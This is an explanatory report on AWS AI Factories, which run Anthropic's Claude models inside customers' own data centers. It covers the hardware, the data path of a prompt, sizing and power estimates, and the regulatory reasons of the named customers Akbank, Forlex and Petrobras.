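# Anthropic's Claude Models On-Premises Through AWS AI Factories

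## What did AWS and Anthropic announce?

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the AI developer Anthropic announced that Anthropic's Claude models can run inside customers' own data centers. Under the name AWS AI Factories, AWS installs and operates its own equipment in the customer's building. It offers Claude on that equipment much as it does in its cloud, rather than giving customers the models as software to install themselves. The offer is mainly for organizations such as banks and government agencies, whose rules require certain data to stay on their own premises.

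### Claude, its weights and the cloud

Claude is a family of large language models, which take in text (the prompt) and write an answer. In June 2026 Amazon listed four classes in the family: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Haiku is fast and cheap and suits well-defined tasks, while Opus suits planning and harder judgments. Mythos is the tier above them, and in June only a small group approved by Anthropic could use its newest version. Claude Fable, released that month, has Mythos-level abilities with added safeguards and is available to all customers.

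Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. For practical purposes, anyone who can copy the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to produce an answer from a prompt is called inference. It happens wherever the weights are, so it requires either sending the prompt there or moving the weights to where the prompt is.

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Amazon counts models from Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI among these "open-weight" models, which an organization with enough hardware can run on its own premises. Claude is a closed-weight model because Anthropic keeps its weights secret. If Anthropic gave the weights to a customer, it would have to trust that customer's staff and security to protect its main product. So the weights stayed on machines controlled by Anthropic or a large cloud company, and customers sent their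 prompts to those machines.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claude on-premises*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that Claude users had to send their prompts to a cloud run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google. According to Cornelißen, this often ruled Claude out for banks, public authorities and other organizations whose data must stay in-house.

AWS organizes its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centers in one area that customers use as a unit. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers through one programming interface, the set of commands a customer's software uses to call a model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS operates Bedrock's inference stack, meaning the machines and software that run the model. In a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the models itself,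 and AWS handles only matters such as login and billing. AWS was therefore already running Claude for Bedrock customers before the announcement. Under the new arrangement, AWS still runs Claude, but in a different building.

Anthropic had already told a few government customers that they could use Claude in AWS GovCloud (US), which AWS runs for American government work, and in the AWS Secret and Top Secret Regions. Access to these Regions is very restricted, but they belong to AWS and are not the customers' own sites.

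### The offering

Amazon's announcement, *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), states that "For the first time, Claude models are available on-premises". On-premises here means in a building that the customer owns or leases. Claude is available in the AI Factory through Bedrock, with the same programming interface as in the cloud, so teams that have already built software on Bedrock can keep their tools. Machines in the customer's data center process the prompt and generate the answer. The "first time" claim covers only Claude, not closed-weight models in general. In the same announcement, Amazon introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a service hosted in AWS's cloud for building AI agents.

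*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026), a report for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, names three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and adds that customers can get a fourth, Fable, only in "a limited number of regions". Wheatley probably means AWS Regions. Every AI Factory connects to a parent AWS Region, and customers reach the installation through that Region. The word could also mean parts of the world, in which case access to Fable would depend on the customer's country.

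Mythos is not on the list. Wheatley also doesn't give version numbers, which matter because Amazon named sixteen versions of Claude on Bedrock in October 2026, from Claude Sonnet 4 to the new Haiku 5.5. The words "Claude Opus" in Amazon's announcement link to a post about Opus 5.5, the newest Opus on the October list. This suggests that on-site customers will get current models, at least at first.

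The restriction on Fable is probably due to the extra policies that apply to it, though this is an inference. When AWS (2026) brought Fable 5.1 to its cloud in September, it wrote that Anthropic had made the model a "Covered Model". Such models carry extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer uses them. Extra retention and review fit poorly with an installation sold on the promise that data stays in the building, so Anthropic and AWS may be releasing Fable more slowly than the other models.

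Customers can also use Anthropic's own applications. Wheatley names Claude Code for software development, Claude Cowork for office and other knowledge work, and the ordinary Claude chatbot. Cornelißen adds that, according to Amazon, customers can configure Claude Code and Cowork to run inference in their AI Factory. Because this is a setting, some copies of Claude Code in a company may not automatically keep their prompts on site, and customers would do well to check.

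In Amazon's description, customers provide "the physical space and power", and AWS deploys and runs the infrastructure, including the AI chips. Wheatley mistakenly writes that all companies have to do "is provide the physical data center hardware", which could mislead a buyer such as a bank into thinking this offering lets it run Claude on servers it already owns. A paragraph later, Wheatley correctly writes that customers bring facilities, power and network connections. SiliconANGLE's report on the original launch, *AWS brings sovereign AI on-prem with new AI Factories* (2025), also described this correctly. Later on the day of Wheatley's article, a second SiliconANGLE reporter, Albertson (2026), wrote in *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* that AWS will deploy, operate and manage the hardware.

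### Dates and status

Reports of the announcement date differ by one day. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), time-stamped 2:58 p.m. UTC on December 1, reports that the companies unveiled the option that day at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas. Amazon published its own announcement at 2 p.m. UTC on December 2. Wheatley's article appeared within a minute of it, and Albertson, covering that day's keynote, called the offering "today's news". Cornelißen also gives December 2.

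The announcement came on December 1, and Amazon's full account is dated December 2. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), an article for British IT teams, also examines the two dates. It adds that the news site TechCrunch reported the announcement came on Tuesday, and December 1 was a Tuesday.

It is less clear what a customer could get in that first week. Amazon writes that the models "are available" and that AI Factories "now delivers" them. KBY Technologies checked Amazon's text and TechCrunch's report for a price, a list of countries, and a statement on whether the offering is generally available or in preview, and found none of these in either. In the cloud business, a preview is usually an early version for trying out, while general availability means that the provider supports the product for ordinary use. AWS announced the "general availability" of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock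 in June and labels Claude Managed Agents a preview, but it gives Claude in AI Factories neither label.

As of December 4, AWS had not posted such a notice on its product page for AI Factories. On that page, AWS tells customers they can use Claude and OpenAI models through Bedrock, with inference "running entirely within your own data center". It lists no price or countries and asks anyone interested to contact their AWS account team.

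The missing price means little, because AI Factories have no list price. In an FAQ that was online in June 2026, AWS explained that it prices each one separately after assessing the planned configuration with the customer. Location, scale and the choice of chips all affect the price. The missing list of countries matters more. KBY Technologies advises British readers not to assume that the offer extends to them, which seems fair, since customers can find out only by asking.

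Claude is also not immediately available to a customer that has no AI Factory yet. AWS says in the same list that it needs roughly three to six months to set one up after the customer hands over a finished data center. On that schedule, an organization that had its building ready and signed on the day of the announcement would have its equipment between March and June 2027. One that already has an AI Factory should be able to add Claude sooner. Amazon describes the organizations it names as "looking to bring Claude on-premises", which suggests that they are not yet running it there. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as "becoming available" through AI Factories. That wording fits the evidence so far better than "available", because customers can order Claude for their own site but nobody has yet shown it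 in use there.

### AI Factories before Claude

AWS (2025) had already called AI Factories "now available" a year earlier, on December 2, 2025, also during re:Invent. Then too, it gave no price and asked customers to contact their account team. The basic arrangement has not changed since. The customer provides data center space and power that it has already secured, and AWS installs and manages everything else. Only that customer, or a group of organizations it chooses (a "trusted community"), may use the AI Factory.

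In its launch story, Amazon said AI Factories were meant to help governments and companies that want to build their own large AI systems. These organizations have to buy chips, find buildings and power, get through long procurement procedures, choose models and negotiate licenses with the models' developers, which Amazon estimated would take several years. An AI Factory would shorten this by working "like a private AWS Region". Amazon also said that governments could use AI Factories for work at every level of classification up to Top Secret. The equipment would include both Nvidia's chips and Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs.

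AI Factories grew out of a much larger project in Saudi Arabia, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in remarks reported by ITWeb, a South African technology news site. AWS was building what it called an "AI Zone" for HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, with up to 150,000 AI chips in a data center that HUMAIN was constructing for the purpose. AWS then considered whether it could offer the same kind of zone to more customers, perhaps in data centers they already had, which led to AI Factories.

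It is unclear which models these first AI Factories offered. At the launch, AWS promised "leading foundation models" through Bedrock and said customers would not need separate contracts with the developers, but it named no models. It still named none in the June 2026 list of questions, but wrote that it was working with "third party and closed weight model providers" to validate their models and make them available. Closed-weight models were therefore part of the plan at least six months before Claude arrived. Customers could also train and run their own models with Amazon SageMaker, AWS's service for building models.

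The cloud version of Bedrock gives only a hint of which other models AI Factories might have offered. *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025), which AWS published at about the time of the launch, announced models from Google, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, Nvidia, Qwen and others. Open-weight models would have been easier to put in a customer's building because their weights aren't secret. But the announcement concerns Bedrock in AWS's Regions and doesn't show which models were available in an AI Factory.

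Claude could have run on the equipment from the start, so a lack of suitable chips does not explain the year's delay. Trainium chips were part of AI Factories from the first day, and ITWeb reports Garman as saying, in the same remarks, that Bedrock traffic for the latest generation of Claude was already running on Trainium. Amazon's explanation concerns security. According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, a Ukrainian report that closely follows TechCrunch's, Amazon says that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises for the first time. Nitro v7 is the 2026 version of the AWS hardware and firmware that isolate customers' workloads from one another and from AWS's own staff. Amazon also says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. Both statements come from the seller, but they fit the history, since AWS had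 the buildings, chips and service in place by December 2025 and still needed Anthropic's permission.

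## How does Claude run inside a customer's data center?

The servers that run Claude are in the customer's building but work as an extension of an AWS Region elsewhere, called the parent Region. A prompt and its answer can stay entirely within the building, depending partly on how the customer sets up its own software. AWS has not publicly explained every part of the route they take.

### Who supplies what

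The customer supplies the cooling as well as space, power and a network connection, according to Cornelißen. Customers that don't own a suitable building can rent data center space from a colocation provider. AWS assesses the site in either case because it backs the installation with service level agreements, contractual promises about matters such as uptime.

AWS supplies the equipment, most importantly the accelerators, which are chips designed for the huge number of multiplications a model requires. In its June 2026 FAQ, written before Claude joined the offering, AWS gave customers a choice of two generations of its own chip, Trainium2 and Trainium3, and four Nvidia products, the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. One AI Factory can contain several types. AWS sells the largest configurations as UltraServers, which link dozens of chips so closely that they can run one model together. It also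 installs ordinary servers, storage and a fast internal network.

That list is already dated. On December 1, AWS chief executive Matt Garman introduced UltraServers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. He said they run models two and a half times as fast as the GB300 version, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), a report for the trade magazine CRN. AWS wrote in June that it planned to bring Vera Rubin to AI Factories once the chips were generally available, but it has not confirmed that it has done so. On December 4, AWS still listed the B300 and GB300 as "upcoming" on its product page, which is probably out of date, since AWS had offered both in the June FAQ. Garman expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers in the second half of 2027, so a customer that orders Trainium3 now could see its successor arrive within months of installation.

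AWS and Anthropic have not announced which of these chips will run Claude on site, but Trainium is the most likely. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, a report from the 2025 launch, quotes Garman as saying that Trainium already handled most of Bedrock's inference. An organization that bought an AI Factory with only Nvidia chips, perhaps to train its own models, should ask whether Claude will run on them. It should also ask about Nitro v7, the security hardware that Amazon cites as one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Garman described the new Nitro card as part of the Vera Rubin UltraServers, and AWS has not published a list of older servers that have it. If Anthropic requires Nitro v7, some existing AI Factories may need new equipment before they can offer Claude.

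Besides the hardware, AWS brings many of its cloud services. Bedrock and SageMaker run in the AI Factory, as do virtual servers and several kinds of storage. It is less clear whether any databases do. Amazon includes "databases" in its description of the equipment, but AWS listed none among the on-site services in June, and the two it mentioned elsewhere in the FAQ, DynamoDB and Aurora, run in the parent Region. This matters for any application that saves its users' conversations in a database.

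Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure, so the customer's technicians cannot repair a failed server, and AWS needs people who can reach the site. Larry Carvalho, an analyst at the consultancy RobustCloud, told TechTarget in 2025 that such a service needs on-site staff to install and maintain the equipment. He said AWS has partners who can install Outposts, an older and smaller AWS product for customers' own buildings, but thought some customers would want Amazon itself to do the work. AWS did not answer TechTarget's questions about its capacity for this.

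AWS has since written that it can enforce nationality or security clearance requirements for local personnel, which implies that it expects to have staff on or near the site. KBY Technologies advises customers to cover practical matters in their own data center rules, including who escorts AWS staff and what happens outside working hours.

### From site assessment to first use

A customer starts by telling its AWS account team what it wants to run. AWS then assesses the site, prepares the data center with the customer, and draws up a configuration. They also plan for growth at this stage, because the building may not have enough floor space and electricity for later expansion.

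This preparation could easily take longer than the installation. AWS estimates three to six months from the handover but gives no estimate for the work before it. A company with a modern hall and spare power may have little to do, while others may need liquid cooling, new electrical equipment or a larger grid connection, which takes years in some places. Amazon's claim that AI Factories save years of building therefore applies best to organizations that already have suitable space and power, which are the customers Amazon says it has in mind.

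AWS says the time needed after the handover depends on how complex the configuration is and whether components are available. Component availability is a real risk at the moment. In its December announcement, Amazon described AI computing capacity as "constrained due to surging demand". A customer that needs Claude by a certain date would want a delivery date in its contract rather than just the general estimate.

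AWS installs the equipment, connects it to the parent Region and sets up a private connection to the customer's own network. The customer's administrator then decides which AWS accounts may use the AI Factory. An AWS account is a container for servers, data and permissions, and a large company usually has many. A bank could give its fraud team and its software developers separate accounts on the same equipment. If several organizations share an AI Factory as a trusted community, AWS also keeps their work separate.

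To run Claude, AWS also has to get the model weights onto the machines. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has described how AWS does this. The customer's administrator gives an application permission to call a Claude model, and a developer directs the application to the right endpoint, the network address that accepts prompts.

If a customer needs more capacity, AWS can add chips, including newer types, through an addendum to the private pricing agreement. Customers can also reserve part of the virtual server capacity for particular workloads, so that one team's training job does not take the machines another team needs. AWS has not explained how these reservations work with Claude, or whether a fixed group of accelerators is set aside for Claude.

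### The link to the parent Region

The customer selects the parent Region. AWS divides its Regions into Availability Zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. An AI Factory appears alongside these zones for the accounts that may use it. A developer can start a server in the company's own building much as they would in one of AWS's, with the same web console and commands.

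TechTarget compares AI Factories to Dedicated Local Zones, an existing AWS product that also puts AWS equipment in a location the customer chooses. The main difference is that AI Factories include large AI systems. Garman's comparison to "a private AWS region" is slightly misleading, because an ordinary AWS Region has its own endpoints and console, while an AI Factory uses those of its parent Region.

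An AI Factory has two network connections. One runs over AWS's global network to the parent Region and gives customers access to most of the services there. The other is on site, where AWS sets up a Direct Connect point of presence that privately links the customer's network to the AI Factory. Traffic between a bank's office systems and Claude, for example, doesn't have to cross the public internet or travel to an AWS data center and back.

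On its security blog, AWS calls AI Factories "physically isolated, dedicated deployments", but it also describes the link to the Region as a normal part of the design. They are isolated in that the customer has its own machines and shares them with nobody outside its trusted community. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of an AI Factory that runs without a network connection.

Whether traffic crosses the link depends partly on whether it belongs to the data plane or the control plane. The data plane does the customer's work, such as reading a prompt and generating an answer. The control plane manages the system by starting and stopping servers, changing settings and granting permissions. AWS promises that the data plane, including training and inference, stays within the AI Factory unless the customer explicitly chooses to integrate it with services in the Region. It makes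 no such promise about the control plane. Administrators manage the AI Factory through the parent Region's console, so at least some of the control plane probably runs in the Region.

Control plane data includes the names of accounts, servers and storage areas, and records of who may use them. It is less sensitive than prompts, but a storage area named after a planned merger would reveal the merger even if every document in it stayed on site. AWS routinely warns cloud customers against putting confidential information in names and tags, and the same caution makes sense here.

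An organization in a country without an AWS Region has to choose a foreign parent Region, so any data sent over the link crosses a border. This may be acceptable if the residency rules cover only the content of documents, but if they also cover logs or user identities, the customer needs to know exactly what AWS sends to the Region.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a loan officer at a bank asks an internal assistant to summarize a credit file. The assistant is an application that uses Claude to write its answers.

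The request starts in that application. If the application runs on the bank's own servers, or on a virtual server in the AI Factory, the credit file is still in the building. But AWS also lets customers use the parent Region's services with the AI Factory, and a bank that already uses AWS may run its applications in that Region. The credit file would then leave the building before it reaches Claude. To get the full benefit of running Claude on site, the bank would have to move the application, or at least the part that handles confidential files.

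Next, the application has to prove that it may use Claude. The loan officer usually signs in through the bank's own identity system. The application then presents AWS credentials with its request, typically as a digital signature, and AWS's access management service checks whether the bank's rules allow the call. This check requires the caller's identity but not the prompt. In AWS's cloud, each Region keeps a working copy of the access rules. AWS has not documented whether an AI Factory also keeps a copy or consults the parent Region, so information about who is calling Claude, and when, may leave the site at this step.

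The request then travels through the on-site Direct Connect point to a Bedrock endpoint. AWS's documentation page *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists two endpoints for each Region. AWS recommends "bedrock-runtime", which accepts requests in Bedrock's own formats and in those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The other, "bedrock-mantle", accepts only the Anthropic and OpenAI formats. Because both endpoints accept Anthropic's format, software that a bank wrote for Anthropic's own service should need few changes.

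The endpoint's location matters more to the bank than which of the two endpoints it uses. AWS writes in its FAQ that customers reach an AI Factory through the parent Region's endpoints. It also writes that Bedrock endpoints "can operate within the AWS AI Factory" to keep prompts and responses inside. Both statements can be true if the Region's endpoint address leads to a machine in the bank's data center, and AWS can arrange its network that way. But "can" suggests that this depends on configuration, which AWS does not describe publicly.

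A wrong setting here could send prompts to the cloud version of Claude without anyone noticing, because the answers would look the same. Bedrock in the cloud also has cross-Region inference, which forwards requests to other Regions with free capacity. An application copied from the cloud might still have it switched on. AWS may well block such requests from an AI Factory, but it hasn't said so. Before using real credit files, the bank could block the cloud version of Claude in its access rules and check whether test prompts still work.

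The request then goes from the endpoint to the "Bedrock distributed inference engine," AWS's name in the FAQ for the software that runs the model. This is probably the same engine that AWS calls Mantle in the cloud. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* describes Mantle as having a "zero operator access" design. As with Bedrock in the cloud, Anthropic has no part in handling the request.

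The engine breaks the credit file and the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and passes them to a group of accelerator chips. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of them, does its part of the calculation, and exchanges results with the others over the internal network. The chips first process the whole prompt and keep the intermediate results in memory. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, reusing those results so they don't have to process the entire credit file again for each token. Amazon explicitly states that all of this happens in the customer's data center, and this part of the route is the best documented.

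The answer returns to the application the same way, through the endpoint and the Direct Connect point. The bank decides what the application does with it. AWS gives ordinary Amazon S3 storage as an example of a Region service that takes data out of the AI Factory, so saving the summary there sends it to the parent Region. S3 Express One Zone is available on site, but a developer could confuse the two because their names are similar. Storing conversation histories in DynamoDB or Aurora also sends them to the parent Region.

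If the bank builds its assistant with Claude Managed Agents, which run in AWS's cloud, Bedrock stores the agent's memory and session history there, as KBY Technologies points out. The assistant would then keep details of the credit file outside the building.

Even when the prompt and the answer both stay in the building, the request leaves records behind. There are at least three kinds:

- *Logs.* AWS cloud services normally record who made a call and when. Bedrock can also log complete prompts and answers if a customer switches this on, and it sends them to S3 or to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AWS lists CloudWatch among the Region services that AI Factory customers can use, so a bank that switches on full logging might export the very text it wanted to keep on site.
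- *Metrics.* These are figures such as the number of requests, the number of tokens and the time each answer took. AWS needs some of them to operate the equipment. They contain no text from the credit file, but they show how heavily the bank uses Claude.
- *Billing data.* Cloud customers usually pay for Claude by the token, which requires a count for each account. AWS has not published how it charges for Claude in an AI Factory. If it also charges by the token there, the counts have to reach its billing system.

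AWS has not published a list of the records that leave an AI Factory. KBY Technologies recommends asking AWS, "What logs, metrics or telemetry leave our premises, and where do they go?" The bank may have trouble finding out for itself. It can watch the traffic on its own network, but AWS operates the machines at both ends of the link to the Region.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* that prompts to Fable 5.1 and its answers can be stored for up to 30 days, and that Amazon personnel may review them for safety. These are the rules for the cloud, and neither company has explained whether they apply to the Fable family in an AI Factory and, if so, where the text would be stored and how reviewers would read it.

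### How much equipment a large model needs

The size of Claude's models is not public, so nobody outside the companies can calculate exactly how much hardware one needs. A made-up model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose it has one trillion weights, also called parameters, and that each takes up one byte of memory. The weights then need

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte.

If developers stored each weight more precisely, in two bytes, the model would need two terabytes. With half a byte per weight, it would need 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

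A Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of fast memory, so the one-terabyte model would need at least seven of them. Nvidia's GB300 system has 288 gigabytes per chip, and four chips would be enough. By coincidence, the largest UltraServers of both kinds have the same total. The Trainium3 version links 144 chips and the GB300 version 72, which gives about 20.7 terabytes in each case:

144 × 144 gigabytes = 72 × 288 gigabytes = 20,736 gigabytes.

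The weights would fill only about 5 percent of the memory in either machine. The model also needs memory during inference for stored intermediate results, like those in the credit file example. These take up space for every user at once and grow with the length of the text, so a customer can't tell from the weights alone whether an UltraServer is too big for one model.

The amount of memory each token needs depends on the model's design. Suppose our model has 100 layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and each layer stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token, for a total of about 200 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token document would take up about 20 gigabytes, and about 50 such documents in use at the same time would need as much memory as all the weights. An UltraServer with one copy of the model would have room for somewhat fewer than 1,000 such documents. In practice the limit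 would be lower, because the software also needs memory and answers become slow when too many people share the same chips.

So the size of an AI Factory can depend more on how many people use it at once, and how much they send, than on the size of the model. A small legal team might need much less than an UltraServer. AWS also offers Nvidia B300 servers with eight chips and just over two terabytes of memory, which could hold the one-terabyte model and about 50 long documents. But AWS has not published a minimum size for an AI Factory, or for Claude in one, and may not be willing to install one that small.

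Power is the other constraint. Server makers rate the 72-chip GB300 system at roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts under full load. That is about as much as 110 average American homes use, all in a single rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. Many company data centers have racks designed for 5 to 10 kilowatts. Running at 135 kilowatts around the clock, one UltraServer would use nearly 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing about $120,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other equipment would add to that.

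There doesn't seem to be an official power figure for the Trainium3 UltraServer, so a direct comparison isn't possible. AWS says Trainium3 produces up to five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, TechTarget reported. This measure is useful to a customer with a fixed power supply because it determines how much work Claude can do in the building. According to Haranas, Garman expects Trainium4 to be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, with twice the memory.

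HUMAIN's site in Saudi Arabia is planned to hold up to 150,000 chips. If all of them were GB300s, at about 1.9 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the rack, they would draw roughly 280 megawatts before cooling, about 2,000 times as much as one UltraServer. A bank that wants Claude for its own staff needs far less, but even one rack may need more power and cooling than its server room can provide, and AWS leaves both to the customer.

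## Which organizations is the offering for?

AI Factories are for organizations that are not allowed to send certain data to an outside cloud, and for those that have a building and electricity but no AI equipment to put there. Amazon's announcement covers both groups, although the three customers it names are mostly in the first.

### The groups the companies name

Amazon says the offering is for public sector organizations, companies in highly regulated industries, and organizations in countries with strict data sovereignty laws. It says some of them must keep certain types of data on their own premises. Amazon also describes organizations that have already invested in data center space and power but need someone else to install and run the AI infrastructure. These organizations want the computing capacity, and they might be allowed to keep their data in the cloud.

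AWS also emphasized capacity in its June FAQ, which described the intended customers as governments that want full control over their data and infrastructure, and companies with "compute intensive AI workloads".

Anthropic also lists chip makers, trading firms and public authorities on its page about the offering, according to Cornelißen. Chip makers and trading firms are probably more worried about secrecy than about data laws. A chip design or a trading strategy can be a company's most valuable possession, and many such companies forbid staff to put it into outside systems. But because these companies set their own policies, they have more freedom than a bank under a legal duty to decide that the ordinary cloud is safe enough.

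Newspapers have described the market slightly differently. *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026), a short report in the Turkish daily Sabah, includes health care along with banking, finance and the public sector. *AWS·앤트로픽, 협력 확대…고객 자체 데이터센터서 '클로드' 구동 지원* (2026), from the South Korean newspaper 메트로신문, lists finance, law and energy, the industries of the three named customers. Hospitals are plausible buyers because they hold very sensitive records, but none of the named customers is a hospital.

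"Strict data laws" can mean several things. A data residency rule requires an organization to store or process data in a given place, more often the country than the organization's own building. Other laws allow data to go abroad if the organization meets certain conditions. Claude in an AI Factory can help with all of these, but it is close to the sole option only when a rule requires processing on site. If data just has to stay in the country, an AWS Region there could be enough, provided the Claude model runs in that Region.

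### Akbank

Akbank, one of Turkey's largest private banks, wants to use Claude to handle customer requests and manage risk. 메트로신문 quotes Gökhan Gökçay, an executive vice president at the bank, who expects Claude to create considerable value in both areas when it runs on AWS in Akbank's own data center. Gökçay also calls AI Factories an important opportunity to build the sovereign infrastructure Turkey needs.

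Accounts differ on whether Akbank is already using Claude on-premises. Amazon counts the bank among the organizations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", while Wheatley writes that it "is using AWS AI Factories and Claude on-premises" for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is more likely to be right. As the seller, Amazon would have good reason to announce a working installation, and Gökçay also speaks of the benefits in the future tense. Akbank could have been using Claude on site the week of the announcement only if it already had an AI Factory in place, and neither company has said that it did.

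Sabah reports that Akbank uses Claude models but doesn't say where they run. The bank may not have an AI Factory, and could be using Claude in the cloud for work that involves no customer data. It does have experience with AI. *Akbank’tan yazılım geliştirmede yapay zeka desteği* (Karahan, 2026), an article for the Turkish news outlet Habertürk, describes an AI agent that reviews code for thousands of Akbank engineers. The agent supports about 10,000 review requests a month, and Gökçay, who heads technology at the bank, says people make the final decisions. Customer support would be a bigger step because the prompts would contain details of people's accounts.

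The rule behind Akbank's interest is probably a 2020 regulation from Turkey's banking regulator, the BDDK, that requires banks to keep their primary and secondary information systems in Turkey. Primary systems are, roughly, the hardware, software and data that a bank uses to do business and meet its legal duties, and secondary systems are the backups that take over if those fail. A Claude installation that reads customers' accounts and helps assess risk would probably count as part of the primary systems, while a coding assistant that never sees customer data might not.

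This rule requires the systems to be in Turkey, but not in the bank's own building. Akbank, for example, could comply by renting a data center in Ankara. The regulation also allows banks to use an outside cloud provider for these systems if the provider either dedicates hardware and software to one bank or runs a "community cloud", whose equipment is reserved for institutions that the BDDK supervises, with separate resources for each. A normal public cloud, where a bank shares machines with other kinds of customers, does not qualify even if it is in Turkey.

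AI Factories fit these terms unusually well because AWS dedicates the equipment to one customer or a chosen group. As of 2025, AWS had no Region in Turkey, so Turkish banks could not use Claude in a local one.

Turkey's Banking Law adds another obstacle to using a foreign cloud. Under Article 73, with some exceptions, a bank may share confidential customer information with third parties only if the customer has requested or instructed it to, even if the customer has already consented. Akbank therefore can't meet the requirement by adding a consent box to its app. Running Claude in the bank's own data center avoids sending the content of prompts abroad, although the bank's lawyers would still have to consider AWS's role as operator.

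The link to the parent Region could also be a problem. Unless AWS has opened a Turkish Region since 2025, Akbank must connect its AI Factory to a foreign one, and at least some management data will probably cross the border. The BDDK might accept this if the data is only technical, but it could object if Akbank needs the foreign Region to keep a primary system running. This link may matter more to the regulator than where the chips are, and Akbank and AWS have not said how they plan to handle it.

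### Forlex

Forlex is a Brazilian company that sells AI-based software for managing legal documents, workflows and law practices. Its co-chief executive, Daniel Bichuetti, says on AWS's product page that Forlex wants to offer its customers "frontier AI like Claude" for "high-stakes legal work". He says Brazilian law firms have strict duties of confidentiality and data protection, so many need sensitive client data to stay in their own data centers.

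Lawyers in Brazil have a strict duty of confidentiality. Under the ethics code of the country's bar association, the OAB, they must keep a client's secrets even if the client has not asked them to. The code allows exceptions only for a good reason, such as a serious threat to someone's life. A lawyer who breaks the duty can face disciplinary proceedings, and revealing a professional secret without just cause can also be a crime. In its 2024 recommendations on generative AI, the OAB told lawyers to protect clients' confidential data when they use such tools.

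None of this requires a law firm to process data on site, or even in Brazil. The rules concern who learns the secret, and a firm may use outside services if it takes enough care. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, doesn't require it either, and permits transfers of personal data to other countries under certain conditions. For example, a company can send data abroad using standard contract clauses that the Brazilian data protection authority published in 2024. AWS has also had a Region in São Paulo since 2011, so Brazilian firms could already keep much of their computing in the country.

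Bichuetti's "need" therefore probably comes from caution and client demands, which can still be decisive in practice. A bank that hires a law firm for a merger may require by contract that its documents stay on the firm's systems, and a partner who would be personally responsible for a leak may not want to risk taking too little care.

AWS and Forlex have not explained whose building the AI Factory would be in. Bichuetti speaks of data staying in the law firms' own data centers, but few firms have room for the equipment or enough work to justify it. Forlex could serve many firms more economically from one AI Factory in a data center that it owns or leases. A firm's documents would then leave its own building, so this would not be on-premises from the firm's point of view. The firm would still gain dedicated equipment under the control of a specialist Brazilian company, which may well be enough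 for its clients.

### Petrobras

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company, is the least clear case of the three. Amazon includes it among the organizations looking to bring Claude on-premises, but Fabiano Sanches, Petrobras's head of cloud architecture, doesn't mention Claude in the statement on AWS's product page. Sanches writes about AI and high-performance computing in general, and says AI Factories bring faster access to computing resources into the company's own data centers "so we can meet regulatory requirements".

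Petrobras already runs some of Latin America's largest supercomputers, which it uses for jobs such as turning seismic surveys into images of the rock beneath the seabed. It has data centers and people who know how to plan for large machines, so it fits well in Amazon's group of customers with space and power. It might want an AI Factory even without Claude. It could run its own scientific models on the Nvidia chips there and use Claude for tasks such as searching engineering documents, though this is a guess.

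Sanches does not name the regulatory requirements. Cornelißen writes that all three customers cite data residency and confidentiality, which is more specific than Sanches's statement. At least two sets of rules could be relevant:

- *Oil data.* Under Brazil's Petroleum Law of 1997, technical data about the country's sedimentary basins, where its oil and gas lie, counts as part of the national petroleum resources. The oil regulator, ANP, is responsible for collecting and managing it. The state therefore has an interest in what Petrobras does with its seismic data.
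- *Government data.* A 2021 instruction from the security office of Brazil's presidency requires federal bodies to keep several kinds of government data in Brazil when they use cloud services. It is uncertain how far this binds Petrobras, which is a company with private shareholders as well as the state.

The Petroleum Law gives the state control over the data without requiring companies to process it in their own buildings. The instruction concerns which country the data is in. If these are the requirements Sanches has in mind, Petrobras could meet them in a Brazilian cloud Region, and it would also have other reasons for wanting to use its own data centers, such as the large amounts of data already stored there. Moving many petabytes of seismic surveys to a cloud is slow and expensive, so it is often easier to install the computers where the data is.

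The same product page quotes a fourth customer, HUMAIN, the Saudi company whose project led to AI Factories. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the company's installation will serve local and global demand for AI computing. HUMAIN is therefore more like a cloud provider than a bank with confidential files. Amazon does not include it among the organizations interested in Claude.

### One customer or a trusted community

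A single organization can have an AI Factory to itself, and Akbank would probably choose this. If the bank gave its departments separate AWS accounts, a customer service application could call Claude without being able to open the risk department's files. The bank would decide how to divide the capacity, and no other organization could slow it down by sending too many requests.

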